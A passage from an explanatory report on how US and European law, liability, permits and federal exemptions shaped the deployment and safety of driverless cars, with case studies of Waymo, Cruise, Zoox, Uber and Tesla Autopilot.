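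A Senate committee approved a companion bill, the AV START Act, that October, but the full Senate never voted on it. Several Democratic senators thought its safety requirements were too weak, and Uber's fatal crash in Tempe the following March strengthened their position. Trial lawyers also objected because they wanted Congress to stop companies from using the terms of a car purchase or a taxi app to force injured people into arbitration. The sponsors offered revisions in December 2018 but failed to pass the bill before that Congress ended.

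The dispute over arbitration was therefore one reason among several for the bill's failure, and there is no good way to tell whether the bill would have passed without the dispute. The two sides disagreed more about where an injured person could bring a claim than about how safe a car had to be. Congress left that disagreement to the courts, as in the injured Cruise rider's case.

The bill's main House sponsors, Bob Latta and Debbie Dingell, introduced similar legislation in 2020 and 2021 without success, according to Smart Cities Dive (2026). Waymo opened its Phoenix service between the two attempts, so a company using cars with ordinary controls evidently did not need a federal statute. The failures probably hurt companies with unusual designs more, because few would build a factory for a car if they could sell only 2,500 a year.

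### Clear statutes and empty roads

Germany and Britain did pass national laws. Germany's Act on Autonomous Driving took effect in July 2021 and allows driverless cars in approved areas. A "technical supervisor", who need not be in the car, must be able to switch it off or authorise a manoeuvre. The car's keeper is liable for injuries even if no one was careless, and must have insurance that also covers the supervisor.

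In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a company that obtains authorisation for a self-driving car answerable for how it drives. A person in the driver's seat cannot be prosecuted for the way the car drove while the system was in control. An act of 2018 requires the insurer to pay the injured person first, then lets it recover the money from whoever was at fault. The 2024 act also sets the safety standard at that of a careful and competent human driver, which is higher than the average driver's. Much of the act depended on detailed regulations, and in 2025 ministers planned to bring it fully into effect in the second half of 2027, with pilot services from spring 2026.

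The United States had no comparable statute when large driverless services began there. Waymo's public service in Phoenix had been running for nine months when the German act took effect. By spring 2025 the company provided more than 250,000 paid rides a week across several American cities, under state rules and ordinary liability law.

A large service can therefore start without a national law that settles who is responsible. The German case also suggests that settling responsibility is not enough for a service to start. Keepers of cars in Germany have been strictly liable for injuries since 1909, so the victim of a driverless car would have known whom to sue long before 2021. But until then, German law provided no regular way to run a car with no driver in it.

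The comparison does not show that uncertainty was harmless, because the countries differed in too many other ways. Alphabet could pay for a decade of losses, and many of the leading engineers already worked in California. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, whereas a German operator needs official approval for both the vehicle and the area where it will run. A company in Germany had a clearer idea of who would pay for a crash but had to pass more checks before it could operate. Governments may also legislate because they want an industry they do not yet have, in which case slow deployment would be a cause of the statute rather than its result.

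Much of the American evidence also comes from one company, Alphabet, which could pay for almost any single crash from its own funds. A start-up that had to persuade an insurer to cover its cars might have gained far more from a law like Germany's.

### Where the law did stop a car

Legal obstacles are easiest to find in the federal vehicle standards, many of which assume a human driver. In 2016 NHTSA told Google that it could treat the software as the "driver" of a small car Google had built without a steering wheel. But the standards also required equipment such as a foot-operated brake, and the agency could not remove those requirements by interpretation. Waymo retired the small car the next year and concentrated on minivans with normal controls. The standards had blocked one type of vehicle, but Waymo could continue its work with another.

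In February 2022, General Motors asked NHTSA to exempt the Origin, a Cruise robotaxi with no steering wheel or pedals. The agency had still not decided by July 2024, when GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, told shareholders that Cruise would use a version of the Chevrolet Bolt instead. She cited the "regulatory uncertainty" around the Origin's design and the Bolt's lower cost. This is unusually direct evidence that unpredictable law ended a product, though Cruise was also recovering from a serious crash in 2023, after which it lost its California permits.

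Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, did get an exemption. It already had permission to run its cars on public roads but could not charge for rides. In September 2025 it asked to be excused from parts of eight standards, according to the law firm Covington's (2026) review of the year's car regulation. NHTSA can generally grant an exemption only if it finds that doing so is in the public interest and that the vehicle is at least as safe as one that complies. NHTSA approved the request on 29 July 2026, about ten months after Zoox applied. Roy (2026), in *Exclusive-Amazon's Zoox wins first US approval for paid robotaxis without human controls*, reports that Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 vehicles in each of the next two years and must send NHTSA extra reports on crashes and on cars that stop where they should not.

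The delay gave little assurance about how well the car could drive, because the comparison with compliant vehicles concerned equipment more than driving. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, told Roy that Zoox's systems exceeded the waived standards, but that the agency still wanted to make sure the automated driving system would "operate appropriately". A company with worse software and an ordinary steering wheel would not have needed the exemption.

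NHTSA has begun to change the standards themselves. Covington lists proposals from 2026 that would excuse cars without manual controls from rules on brake pedals, windscreen wipers and visible gear positions. One existing rule requires a label with tyre information on the "driver's side", which these cars do not have. In September the U.S. Department of Transportation made "regulatory certainty" one of four aims in *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy* and promised the first federal standards for how competently automated vehicles drive.

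Tesla, by contrast, deployed its Cybercab without an exemption, though the car also has no steering wheel or pedals. Bode reported that federal regulators were investigating. Zoox had to wait before it could charge passengers, while any penalty for Tesla would come after its cars were on the road. If Tesla escapes serious consequences, other companies will have less reason to apply for exemptions.

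A federal safety rule burdened developers of driverless trucks but did not keep Aurora from launching. The rule requires the driver of a stopped truck to get out and place warning devices on the road, and Aurora asked to use lights on the cab instead. According to Covington, the federal truck-safety agency refused, Aurora sued and later dropped the case, and the agency granted a temporary waiver in January 2026. Aurora had already begun driverless freight runs in Texas in spring 2025, though it soon put an observer back in the driver's seat at the truck manufacturer's request.

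Cities and states can be harder to work around. In Washington, D.C., a bill on the deployment of autonomous vehicles stalled in a council committee in November 2026 (Collins, 2026, *Amid Questions About Workforce Development, Autonomous Vehicle Legislation Fails in Committee*). Opponents raised concerns about lost jobs as well as public safety, so better engineering could address only some of their concerns, as with California's trucks.

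### What the 2026 bills would change

Two bills before Congress in 2026 would reduce states' power to refuse driverless cars. Both depend on a safety case, which is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Neither had become law by early December.

| | SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 | BUILD America 250 Act (truck provisions) |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles covered | Vehicles with automated driving systems | Automated commercial vehicles that cross state lines |
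| What the safety case must show | No unreasonable risk of accidents, death or injury | At least as safe as a human-driven vehicle |
| State rules displaced | Bans on making or selling a vehicle that has a safety case; state crash-reporting duties | State truck-safety rules that conflict with federal ones, as for ordinary trucks |
| Furthest stage reached | Subcommittee, 12–11, February 2026 | Full committee, 62–2, May 2026 |

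The U.S. House of Representatives' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* would leave states in charge of traffic law, registration, insurance, vehicle inspections and congestion. Its effect on operating permits, such as those California requires, is less clear. The bill would stop a state from prohibiting, "in whole or in part", the sale of a qualifying vehicle or its introduction into interstate commerce. A company could argue that withholding a permit amounts to such a prohibition, and the state could reply that it is regulating the use of cars rather than their sale. Adam Raviv of the law firm Sidley thought a draft might still allow rules for vehicles already in use, according to Smart Cities Dive. The bill is meant to replace conflicting state rules, but its wording could lead to years of litigation.

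Under the bill, preparing a safety case and reporting crashes "does not exempt a person from liability at common law", so someone in Jenifer Hanki's position could still, at least in principle, sue over a driverless car's design.

Similar wording in federal car-safety law has not always protected such claims. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the plaintiff argued that her 1987 car should have had a driver's airbag. The Supreme Court blocked her claim because the government had deliberately let manufacturers choose among several kinds of restraint, and a verdict for her would have removed that choice. In *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011), the court allowed a claim about a missing shoulder belt because letting manufacturers choose the type of belt was not an important aim of the federal rule.

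The SELF DRIVE Act would create a choice of this kind. Federal standards could no longer require manual controls in a fully driverless car if passengers had a way to make it stop safely and get out. If a passenger sued because a car had no brake pedal, the manufacturer would cite *Geier*, the passenger would cite *Williamson*, and a court would have to decide how much the choice mattered to Congress. A claim that the software should have detected a cyclist looks less likely to be preempted, because the bill doesn't specify how often the software must succeed.

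For the same reason, the bill would give a company little guidance on how safe its car has to be. Its "unreasonable risk" standard resembles the test that juries already apply to a design. The manufacturer would also judge its own safety case and have to hand it over only when NHTSA asked. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, told Congress that this was "problematic", Smart Cities Dive reports. In his written testimony, Brooks (2026) also objected to the bill's "broad and unnecessary assertion of federal authority".

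The bill would require companies to report their total automated miles every quarter. Researchers comparing crash rates between states lack mileage figures, and these reports would supply them if NHTSA broke the miles down by place. The bill does not itself require a breakdown by state, and the reporting requirement would end five years after the government issued the final rule creating it.

The truck provisions set a clearer target because automated trucks can be measured against human-driven ones. Peters, Fischer and Little (2026) explain in *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* that the Department of Transportation would have two years to write the standard. Despite the paper's title, only a committee had passed the bill. A human would still have to be aboard trucks carrying certain hazardous materials and vehicles that mainly carry children. Existing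 law lets the department override a stricter state truck rule if the rule has no safety benefit, is incompatible with federal rules or unreasonably burdens trade between states. The bill would confirm that this power extends to automated trucks, so parts of California's new permit system could be challenged. Peters and colleagues mention no clause on common-law liability. Injured people could presumably still sue, but a court would have to decide whether a particular claim conflicted with the new standard.

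Neither bill is likely to pass easily. Dingell, who had helped write the SELF DRIVE Act, withdrew her sponsorship and voted against it in February. *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reported that Waymo's industry group wanted the bill and unions resisted it. By June the full committee had still not reached a consensus. Davis (2026), writing for a campaign group that opposes the BUILD America 250 Act, reported in *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027* that the full House had not debated it by early November and was unlikely to do so before the new Congress met in January. Bills that have not passed by then lapse. The truck provisions may well return, because Rick Larsen, the Democrat likely to lead the transportation committee, has said it will not start "from scratch", according to *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous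 New Transportation Bill* (Wilson, 2026).

### Sorting the delays

Technical problems are the most likely explanation for the long delay before 2020. In 2015 Volvo promised to accept full liability whenever one of its cars was driving itself, which removed much of the doubt about who would pay. It had planned to give 100 such cars to families in Gothenburg by 2017, but it still postponed this to 2021 after finding more problems to solve than it had expected. Uber, another leading company, also had far to go when one of its cars crashed in Tempe in 2018, because its software could not allow for a pedestrian who crossed away from a crosswalk. These cases don't rule out that the law affected how quickly engineers solved such problems.

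Lack of money ended several projects, but its effect is hard to separate from that of technology, because investors might have waited if the cars had been closer to working. Ford and Volkswagen stopped funding their joint developer, Argo AI, in October 2022, and Ford said that profitable self-driving cars at scale were still a long way off. GM gave up on robotaxis in December 2024 after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise, citing the time and money it would take to expand in a competitive market. Companies also have a reason to describe a technical failure as a business decision, so their statements are good evidence that funding ran out but weaker evidence of why.

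Applications and decisions for permits and exemptions are dated, so the waits can be measured. Zoox waited about ten months for permission to charge for rides, GM waited 29 months for a decision on the Origin and never received one, and California did not allow tests of heavy driverless trucks until 2026. A waiting period is only an upper limit on the delay the law caused, because the company may not have been ready to launch when it applied. These cases also involve unusual vehicles or particular places, so they cannot explain why a modified minivan took until 2020 to carry the public around Phoenix.

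The evidence that liability caused delay is the weakest. The opinion article *Why are trial lawyers blocking robot cars?* (Carney, 2026) calls the industry that profits from car accidents the biggest obstacle to safer cars. Trial lawyers did help hold up the bill in 2018, but that doesn't show that companies delayed cars because they feared verdicts. None of the main withdrawals fits that explanation. Ford and GM blamed cost and time, and GM's complaint about the Origin concerned federal approval. Fear of lawsuits may still have stopped projects before anyone outside the company heard of them, or persuaded managers to keep an operator in the car for another year. Internal records of launch decisions could reveal this if a court forced a company to disclose them.

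## What made driverless-car companies invest in safety

Companies rarely explain why they postponed a launch, but federal rules require them to report crashes, and Waymo also publishes its mileage. Waymo says its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026. Human drivers covering the same distance in the same places would have been in about 58 crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, while Waymo's cars were in about three, or 95% fewer. Waymo's cars were also in 82% fewer crashes that caused any injury and 86% fewer that injured a cyclist. These figures include crashes that were someone else's fault.

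### Comparing a robotaxi with a human driver

Waymo estimates how often human drivers crash from police records and mileage estimates for passenger cars in the areas where it operates, excluding freeways. Many people don't report minor crashes, while Waymo has to report even small ones, so the company focuses on crashes that cause injuries or deploy airbags. Federal researchers estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo assumes that about 147 took place for every 100 in the police records. It doesn't adjust the figures for serious injuries or airbag deployments in this way, which probably makes those comparisons less favourable to its cars.

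Waymo also counts the vehicles in crashes rather than the crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has crashed after 100. A robotaxi that hits someone else's car after 100 miles has the same crash rate as each of those drivers, but it would look twice as dangerous if Waymo compared it with one crash per 200 miles. Finally, Waymo gives more weight to human crashes in the districts where its cars drive most, because busy districts have more crashes.

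Waymo's own researchers developed these methods, but they published them in peer-reviewed journals and released the data. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that car insurers fund, published an independent check in July 2026. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. IIHS researchers read each crash report and judged whether an ordinary driver would have reported the crash to the police. By that standard, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. The injury result is close to Waymo's own figure.

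The estimates for single cities are less certain. In San Francisco, IIHS found only 35% fewer reportable crashes, whereas Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. The two figures cover different years and kinds of crash. But Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in San Francisco, 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, is higher than the 4.06 reportable crashes of any kind per million miles that Smart Cities Dive gives for human drivers across the four cities in the IIHS study. Waymo's corrections for unreported crashes and busy districts probably make a large difference in San Francisco.

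Waymo's cars also drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped, as analysts pointed out to Quartz (2026), and they have driven little in snow. The results don't show how well the software would work elsewhere. Waymo also hasn't driven far enough to compare deaths. American drivers have a little over one fatal accident per 100 million miles, so average drivers would have had only about three over the distance Waymo has covered.

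Crash counts also exclude harm that involves no collision. A robotaxi that blocks an ambulance may delay a patient's care by several minutes. In July 2026 the Department of Transportation told developers to stop their cars from obstructing police, fire engines and ambulances. It called a car that cannot deal safely with them "a danger to the general public", according to Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders*.

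### What the insurance claims add

Crash reports don't establish who was to blame, but claims against a driver's insurance give some indication. The insurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with a human baseline drawn from more than 500,000 claims. Waymo had nine property damage claims and two injury claims, while human drivers would have had 78 and 26 over the same distance, according to Human Progress' *Waymo is safer than even the most advanced human driven vehicles*.

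Some of that advantage might have come from newer cars, so Swiss Re also compared Waymo with human-driven cars from the 2018 to 2021 model years, which often have features such as automatic emergency braking. Waymo still had 86% fewer property claims and 90% fewer injury claims. Waymo's *New Swiss Re study* (2024) uses liability claims as a stand-in for collisions that were the insured driver's fault.

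Claims are an imperfect measure, because people can claim without a good case and injured people may not claim at all. Both of Waymo's injury claims were still open when the study appeared. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, also criticised an earlier Swiss Re study for relying on estimates of how far insured people drive each year. An error in those estimates would change the human claim rate, but only a very large error could account for a 90% gap.

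### A formula for fault

Waymo's safety record doesn't show why the company tried to make its cars safe. Liability may have influenced how engineers defined a safe manoeuvre, which they had to do before any court had ruled on one.

In 2017, the year Intel bought it, the Israeli driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed a definition of safe driving called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Its engineers Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua set it out in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They thought the public would accept no more than about one death per billion hours of driving. Proving by test driving that a car met this target would take some 30 billion miles, and the company might have to start again each time it changed the software. No one could promise that a car would never be in an accident, because another driver can always hit it,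 so the engineers aimed for a car that would never cause one.

To do that, they had to define when a car causes an accident. For two cars in the same lane, RSS sets a minimum gap:

d = rt + at²/2 + (r + at)²/(2b) − f²/(2c)

Here r is the speed of the rear car, f the speed of the front car, and t the time the rear car needs to respond. During that time the rear car might still be accelerating, at up to a. It then brakes at a rate of at least b, while the front car brakes at a rate of at most c. If the result is negative, no gap is needed.

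Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, about 45 miles per hour. The rear car takes half a second to respond, during which it might accelerate at 2 metres per second squared, and then it brakes at 4. The front car might brake at 8. The rear car covers 10.25 metres before it starts to brake and another 55.1 metres before it stops, while the front car stops in 25 metres. The rear car therefore has to stay at least 40.4 metres behind.

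Under RSS, if the rear car follows too closely, at 30 metres, and hits the front car when it brakes, the rear car is to blame. If the rear car was keeping a safe distance and a third car cut in 15 metres ahead, the third car created the danger. The rear car then has half a second to respond and must brake at 4 m/s² or harder until the gap is safe again. If it does so and still hits the third car, the third car is to blame. RSS has similar rules for junctions and for places where a parked car might hide a pedestrian. It also requires a car to avoid a crash that someone else is causing if it can do so without causing another.

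If courts adopted such a formula, companies would have something close to the clear standard in Craswell and Calfee's theory. But the minimum gap depends heavily on the values used in the formula. If the rear car could be assumed to brake at 6 metres per second squared instead of 4, the gap would fall from 40.4 metres to 22. Mobileye wanted regulators to choose the values. A technical standard published by the engineering association IEEE in 2022 lists the kinds of assumption a developer should make but does not set their values. Neither the formula nor the standard binds American courts, and a jury could still find that a car that kept the minimum gap should have done more.

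RSS also assumes that the car has correctly detected what is around it. It would not have saved Elaine Herzberg, because Uber's software did not recognise that she was crossing the road. A following distance also would not have helped much in Jenifer Hanki's case, in which a passenger opened the door of a stationary car.

A company that worried only about blame might also neglect crashes that other people cause. In Waymo's data, injury crashes between vehicles at junctions are 96% below the human benchmark, but rear-end injury crashes are only 48% below it, which may reflect how little a car can do to avoid being hit from behind. That is still fewer than human drivers have, so Waymo's engineers evidently prevented some crashes for which the company would not have been blamed.

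### The attentive driver and the safety case

Waymo compares its software with a human driver who is sober and always watching the danger ahead. This is a higher standard than the average driver, since some drivers are drunk or looking at their phones. Nobody drives attentively all the time, so Waymo cannot take this driver's crash rate from police records. It simulates the driver using research on how quickly people react to unexpected events in traffic.

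In 2022 Waymo applied the method to reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. It simulated each crash twice, replacing the driver who had to respond to someone else's mistake once with the attentive human model and once with Waymo's software. The human model avoided 62.5% of the crashes and the software avoided 75%. Both percentages come from a small number of crashes, and Waymo ran the simulations itself.

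Waymo's comparison with an attentive driver also resembles a legal test. Chen and Shladover describe a proposal by the engineer Philip Koopman and colleagues that a company should escape liability if its car handled a situation as well as an attentive, unimpaired "reasonable human driver" would have. The proposal is a stricter version of the human comparison that Bryant Walker Smith suggested after the Nilsson crash, and Britain chose a similar standard in 2024. A company that has tested its car this way already has part of a defence in court. But the test is also good engineering, so Waymo's use of it does not show whether lawyers or engineers had more influence.

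Waymo uses a safety case to decide whether to release new software. Its broadest claim is that the car poses no unreasonable risk when it drives without a human. Engineers divide this into narrower claims about the vehicle's equipment, its driving and the company's operations. A claim about driving might be that the car stops for a school bus with flashing lights. The engineers then decide how often the car may fail and collect evidence from simulations, test tracks and roads. Reviewers outside the engineering team check whether the evidence supports each claim and whether the narrower claims together support the broadest one.

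A safety case requires a company to write down how much risk it has accepted and why. The document might help the company show a jury that it took reasonable care, but an injured person's lawyer could use it to show that the company knew about a danger. The document also offers little protection against a hazard that nobody thought to include.

American law did not require a safety case when Waymo adopted the method, and other countries may require one before Congress does. In June 2026 a United Nations forum, with American support, adopted a global regulation for automated driving whose draft required manufacturers to submit a valid safety case, according to NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026).

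### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi and drove away. The robotaxi braked hard but hit her and stopped with her underneath. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact and did not detect where she was. The robotaxi therefore pulled over, as Cruise had programmed it to do after a minor crash, and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

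The other driver caused the first collision and Cruise's software caused the dragging, but the company's public account concentrated on the other driver. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise later hired to investigate, found that staff knew about the dragging by the next morning. Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with correcting reports that their car had started the accident. In meetings with officials, employees played or tried to play the full video, sometimes over a poor internet connection, and did not mention the dragging. They hoped officials would notice it in the video. Cruise's early written reports to NHTSA also left it out.

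California's DMV said it learned of the dragging from another agency. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's driverless permits because it considered the cars unsafe and thought Cruise had misrepresented their safety. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide two days later. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned in November, and in December the company dismissed nine other executives and cut about a quarter of its staff.

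| Consequence for Cruise | Size |
|---|---|
| State utilities commission's penalty | $112,500 |
| Criminal fine for a false report | $500,000 |
| NHTSA's civil penalty | $1.5 million |
| Settlement with the pedestrian | $8 million to $12 million, according to press reports |
| General Motors' planned cut in Cruise's 2024 spending | About $1 billion |

The three official penalties totaled about $2.1 million, and all were for what Cruise had failed to disclose. The settlement for the injury cost roughly five times as much. Both were small compared with the billions GM spent on Cruise. Losing the permits did far more damage, because Cruise could no longer run its main service or show investors that it was growing.

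Cruise had not resumed driverless rides for the public when GM gave up on robotaxis in 2024. GM might have given up even without the crash because of the expense and the competition, so the planned spending cut does not measure the cost of the crash alone.

### Reports, recalls and specific fixes

Cruise's federal penalties were based on a 2021 NHTSA order that requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance. Before the order, the agency often learned of crashes from the news. NHTSA says its follow-up with companies about these reports contributed to seven formal investigations and seven recalls between June 2025 and July 2026.

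The reports are less useful for comparing companies, because the order does not require them to report mileage. IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, which has the most impressive record in the industry, because no other company voluntarily provided its driverless miles. NHTSA has asked to renew the reporting requirement for three years, in a less demanding form than the original.

Companies usually carry out a driverless-car recall by changing the software. After one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they behaved following a collision. Waymo recalled its cars in June 2026 because some of them had driven past signs closing freeway ramps and into construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists one such event in Phoenix on 11 April and five more on 19 April. Waymo's safety committee began reviewing them the next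 day. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026) reports that the company restricted freeway driving in May and then recalled nearly 3,900 cars.

Waymo called the recall voluntary in a statement that The Washington Times (2026) published, but American law requires a manufacturer that finds a safety defect to tell NHTSA and fix it. Waymo did, however, begin its review and restrict its cars before the recall. The incidents also show a gap in Waymo's headline figures, which leave out freeways.

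Waymo's school-bus recall is a clearer example of outside pressure making a company work on a particular fault. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after a Waymo drove around a stopped school bus in Atlanta, and the company recalled its software that December. Austin's school district reported that the cars kept passing its buses after Waymo had changed the software, so the first fix may not have been good enough.

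The Department of Transportation has promised federal driving standards meant to prevent such failures, and NHTSA began work on them in March 2026. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the agency intends to define "behavioral competencies" and tests for them, and to finish before President Trump's term ends. NHTSA's administrator wants a manufacturer to be able to "know with certainty" whether its car complies. Federal law requires such standards to be objective, so the agency will have to choose the kind of numbers that Mobileye left open.

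Rules about equipment have moved faster. According to Carter (2026), in *NHTSA Proposes Cyan Lights For AVs, And Other Conveniently Tesla-Specific Changes*, NHTSA proposed new specifications in October for cars without manual controls, including cyan lights. The colour of a light is much easier to specify than how a car should behave when a police officer directs it through a red light.

### Two companies under the same law

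Ordinary liability gave these companies only a modest financial reason to be careful. If Waymo had caused as many injury claims as human drivers, 26 over 25.3 million miles, and each had cost $100,000 (an invented figure), the total would have been $2.6 million. That is about 10 cents a mile, a small part of a taxi fare. A jury could award far more for a death or for reckless conduct, so the fear of one terrible case may have mattered more than the expected cost of many ordinary ones, though that fear is hard to observe from outside a company.

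The power to withdraw a permit was a much greater threat. But requiring permits had not protected the pedestrian whom a Cruise car dragged. California's utilities commission had allowed the company to expand its paid driverless service less than two months earlier. Officials also couldn't act on an incident until they knew what had happened, so the permit's effectiveness depended on the reporting they received.

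Concern for reputation had mixed effects. Waymo has a strong commercial reason to publish good safety figures, since passengers and city governments have to trust a car with no driver. Cruise cared about its reputation too, but its leaders tried to protect it by defending the car and leaving out the worst part of the story. Reputation encourages safety only if a company expects the public to find out about its failures.

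None of these pressures easily explains why Waymo and Cruise performed so differently in the same city. Chen and Shladover compared the two companies' driverless cars in San Francisco in 2022 and 2023, using crash reports and mileage that the companies had to file with the authorities. They also calculated a crash rate for Uber's human drivers there in 2020.

| | Miles | Crashes | Crashes per million miles |
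|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, driverless | 994,842 | 14 | 14.1 |
| Cruise, unpaid driverless service | 461,045 | 27 | 58.6 |
| Cruise, paid driverless service | 266,021 | 17 | 63.9 |
| Uber, human drivers | 139,048,544 | 2,158 | 15.5 |

Cruise's cars crashed about four times as often as Waymo's. If the companies had been equally safe, Waymo would have had about 34 of their 58 crashes instead of 14, a difference unlikely to be due to chance alone. Most of the crashes were minor, and only two of Cruise's caused injuries. The companies may also have driven at different hours and on different streets. Chen and Shladover considered the samples too small to show whether either company was safer than human drivers, who may also not have reported all their crashes.

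Both companies faced the same courts and needed permits from the same two agencies. Both also had parent companies that could pay for almost any accident, so the bankruptcy problem in Shavell's theory doesn't distinguish them. The law may have made both more careful, but it cannot by itself explain the difference between them.

Company culture is the obvious alternative explanation, though people tend to credit culture once they know how a company fared. Quinn Emanuel blamed Cruise's handling of the crash on poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. Waymo says it put safety first in technical decisions. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) argues that cameras are not enough and that a car needs several kinds of sensor, which no federal standard required. But Waymo had started four years before Cruise, and its better record in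 2023 may partly reflect the extra time.

Uber, too, made its largest known safety changes only after one of its cars killed someone. Cruise lost its permits and then its funding, while Waymo went on to drive hundreds of millions of miles. Some of the industry's improvement therefore came from a company with a worse record leaving, rather than from companies becoming more careful because they feared the law.

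## Leaving the human supervisor to carry the blame

Waymo and Cruise ran cars with nobody at the wheel, so neither company could say that a driver should have stepped in. Companies that kept a human formally in charge could put a car on the road before its software could drive alone, and after a crash they could blame the person who was supposed to be watching. Uber used a version of this argument in 2016, when it said its cars didn't require a Californian permit because they needed constant monitoring. Keeping a supervisor avoids delay, but it makes the car safer only if the supervisor can watch it closely and step in when needed.

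### Why people supervise machines badly

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Elish (2019) describes how people come to blame an accident on a human operator who had little control over the automated system involved. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a collision to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the operator takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology.

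One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people aboard. Ice blocked the sensors that measured airspeed, and control passed from the autopilot to the pilots. Two of them had spent most of their flying hours in highly automated aircraft. One pulled the nose up, which stalled the plane. Pilots recover from a stall by pushing the nose down, but by then the angle was so extreme that the computer rejected the reading and stopped the stall warning. Each time a pilot lowered the nose, the reading became valid and the warning started again, so the right action seemed to cause the warning. American news reports emphasised the pilots' confusion and said less about the sensors, which Airbus already knew could freeze and had begun to replace.

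Elish cites decades of research on why such handovers fail. People pay less attention as a machine does more of the work, and they lose skills they no longer practise. They then have to take over suddenly, in a situation the machine could not handle. Under American certification rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take control, so if the handover then goes wrong, officially only the pilot can have failed.

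Elish chose a few famous accidents and studied public blame rather than court judgments, so the article doesn't show how often operators take the blame unfairly. It also includes a counterexample. The Therac-25 radiation machine of the 1980s gave overdoses that its operators could not see, and the press blamed the software. Flying also became much safer as automation spread, which suggests that people and machines can share control successfully. But airline pilots are trained and usually have minutes to react at cruising height, while most drivers get no training in supervising software and may have only seconds. Google decided that it could not reasonably solve the handover problem in cars and concentrated on removing the need for a supervisor.

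### The operator and the company in Tempe

Within days of Elaine Herzberg's death in Tempe, the city's police chief told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault but that charges against the car's operator, Rafaela Vasquez, were possible. The local prosecutor, who had worked with Uber on a campaign against drunk driving, passed the case to another county. In March 2019 that county's attorney found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation", in a letter quoted in *Liability Design for Autonomous Vehicles and Human-Driven Vehicles* (Di, Chen and Talley, 2020). The NTSB did not publish its findings about Uber's safety culture until eight months after the letter.

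Zarra recounts in *The cost of AI-driven accidents* that prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Nobody faced charges for removing the second operator or for delaying the car's emergency braking.

Elish's idea only partly fits this case. Uber had made the car depend on one person's attention, but Vasquez could have prevented the crash by watching the road.

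Blaming Vasquez would not have saved Uber much money in a civil suit, because employers generally have to pay for harm their employees carelessly cause at work. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of her death. Blaming the human supervisor saves a company more when the supervisor is a customer, like a Tesla driver, or works for someone else, like most surgeons who operate through a robot.

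### What Tesla told its drivers

Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot, combines cruise control that adjusts to traffic with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. When Tesla introduced Autosteer in 2015, its chief executive, Elon Musk, said that drivers had to keep their hands on the wheel and that this was "not a case of abdicating responsibility". But Tesla stated in one commercial that "the person in the driver's seat is only there for legal reasons". Tesla had staged parts of the commercial, and one of its cars crashed during filming.

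*Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), a pretrial ruling in *Benavides v. Tesla* by the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, includes both facts. The case concerned George McGee, who was driving his Model S home to Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019. Autopilot limited the car to 45 miles per hour on that road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62. This overrode the cruise control, and a message on the screen warned that the cruise control would not brake. Autosteer kept working. McGee then dropped his phone and reached down for it.

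The road ended at a junction with a stop sign. The car detected the sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but it did not sound an alarm or brake. It hit the Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. Benavides, 22, died, and Angulo was seriously injured.

In its manual, Tesla said Autosteer was for use "only on highways and limited-access roads with a fully attentive driver". But Tesla let drivers turn it on where McGee was driving, on a two-lane country road that pedestrians often used. In 2017 the NTSB had asked Tesla to restrict Autopilot to the conditions it was designed for.

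Tesla also had evidence that McGee was not paying attention. Autopilot shut off if a driver ignored enough warnings, which the court's order calls a "strikeout". McGee had 23 strikeouts in three months. He often pulled over, shifted into Park and back into Drive, and resumed Autopilot. On the day of the crash, he had already had one strikeout and was one warning chime away from another. Tesla's system recorded all this but did not significantly restrict his use of Autopilot.

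McGee accepted that it was his job to watch the road. An expert for the plaintiffs conceded that McGee could have dropped his phone and crashed even without Autopilot. But McGee also testified that he had expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle.
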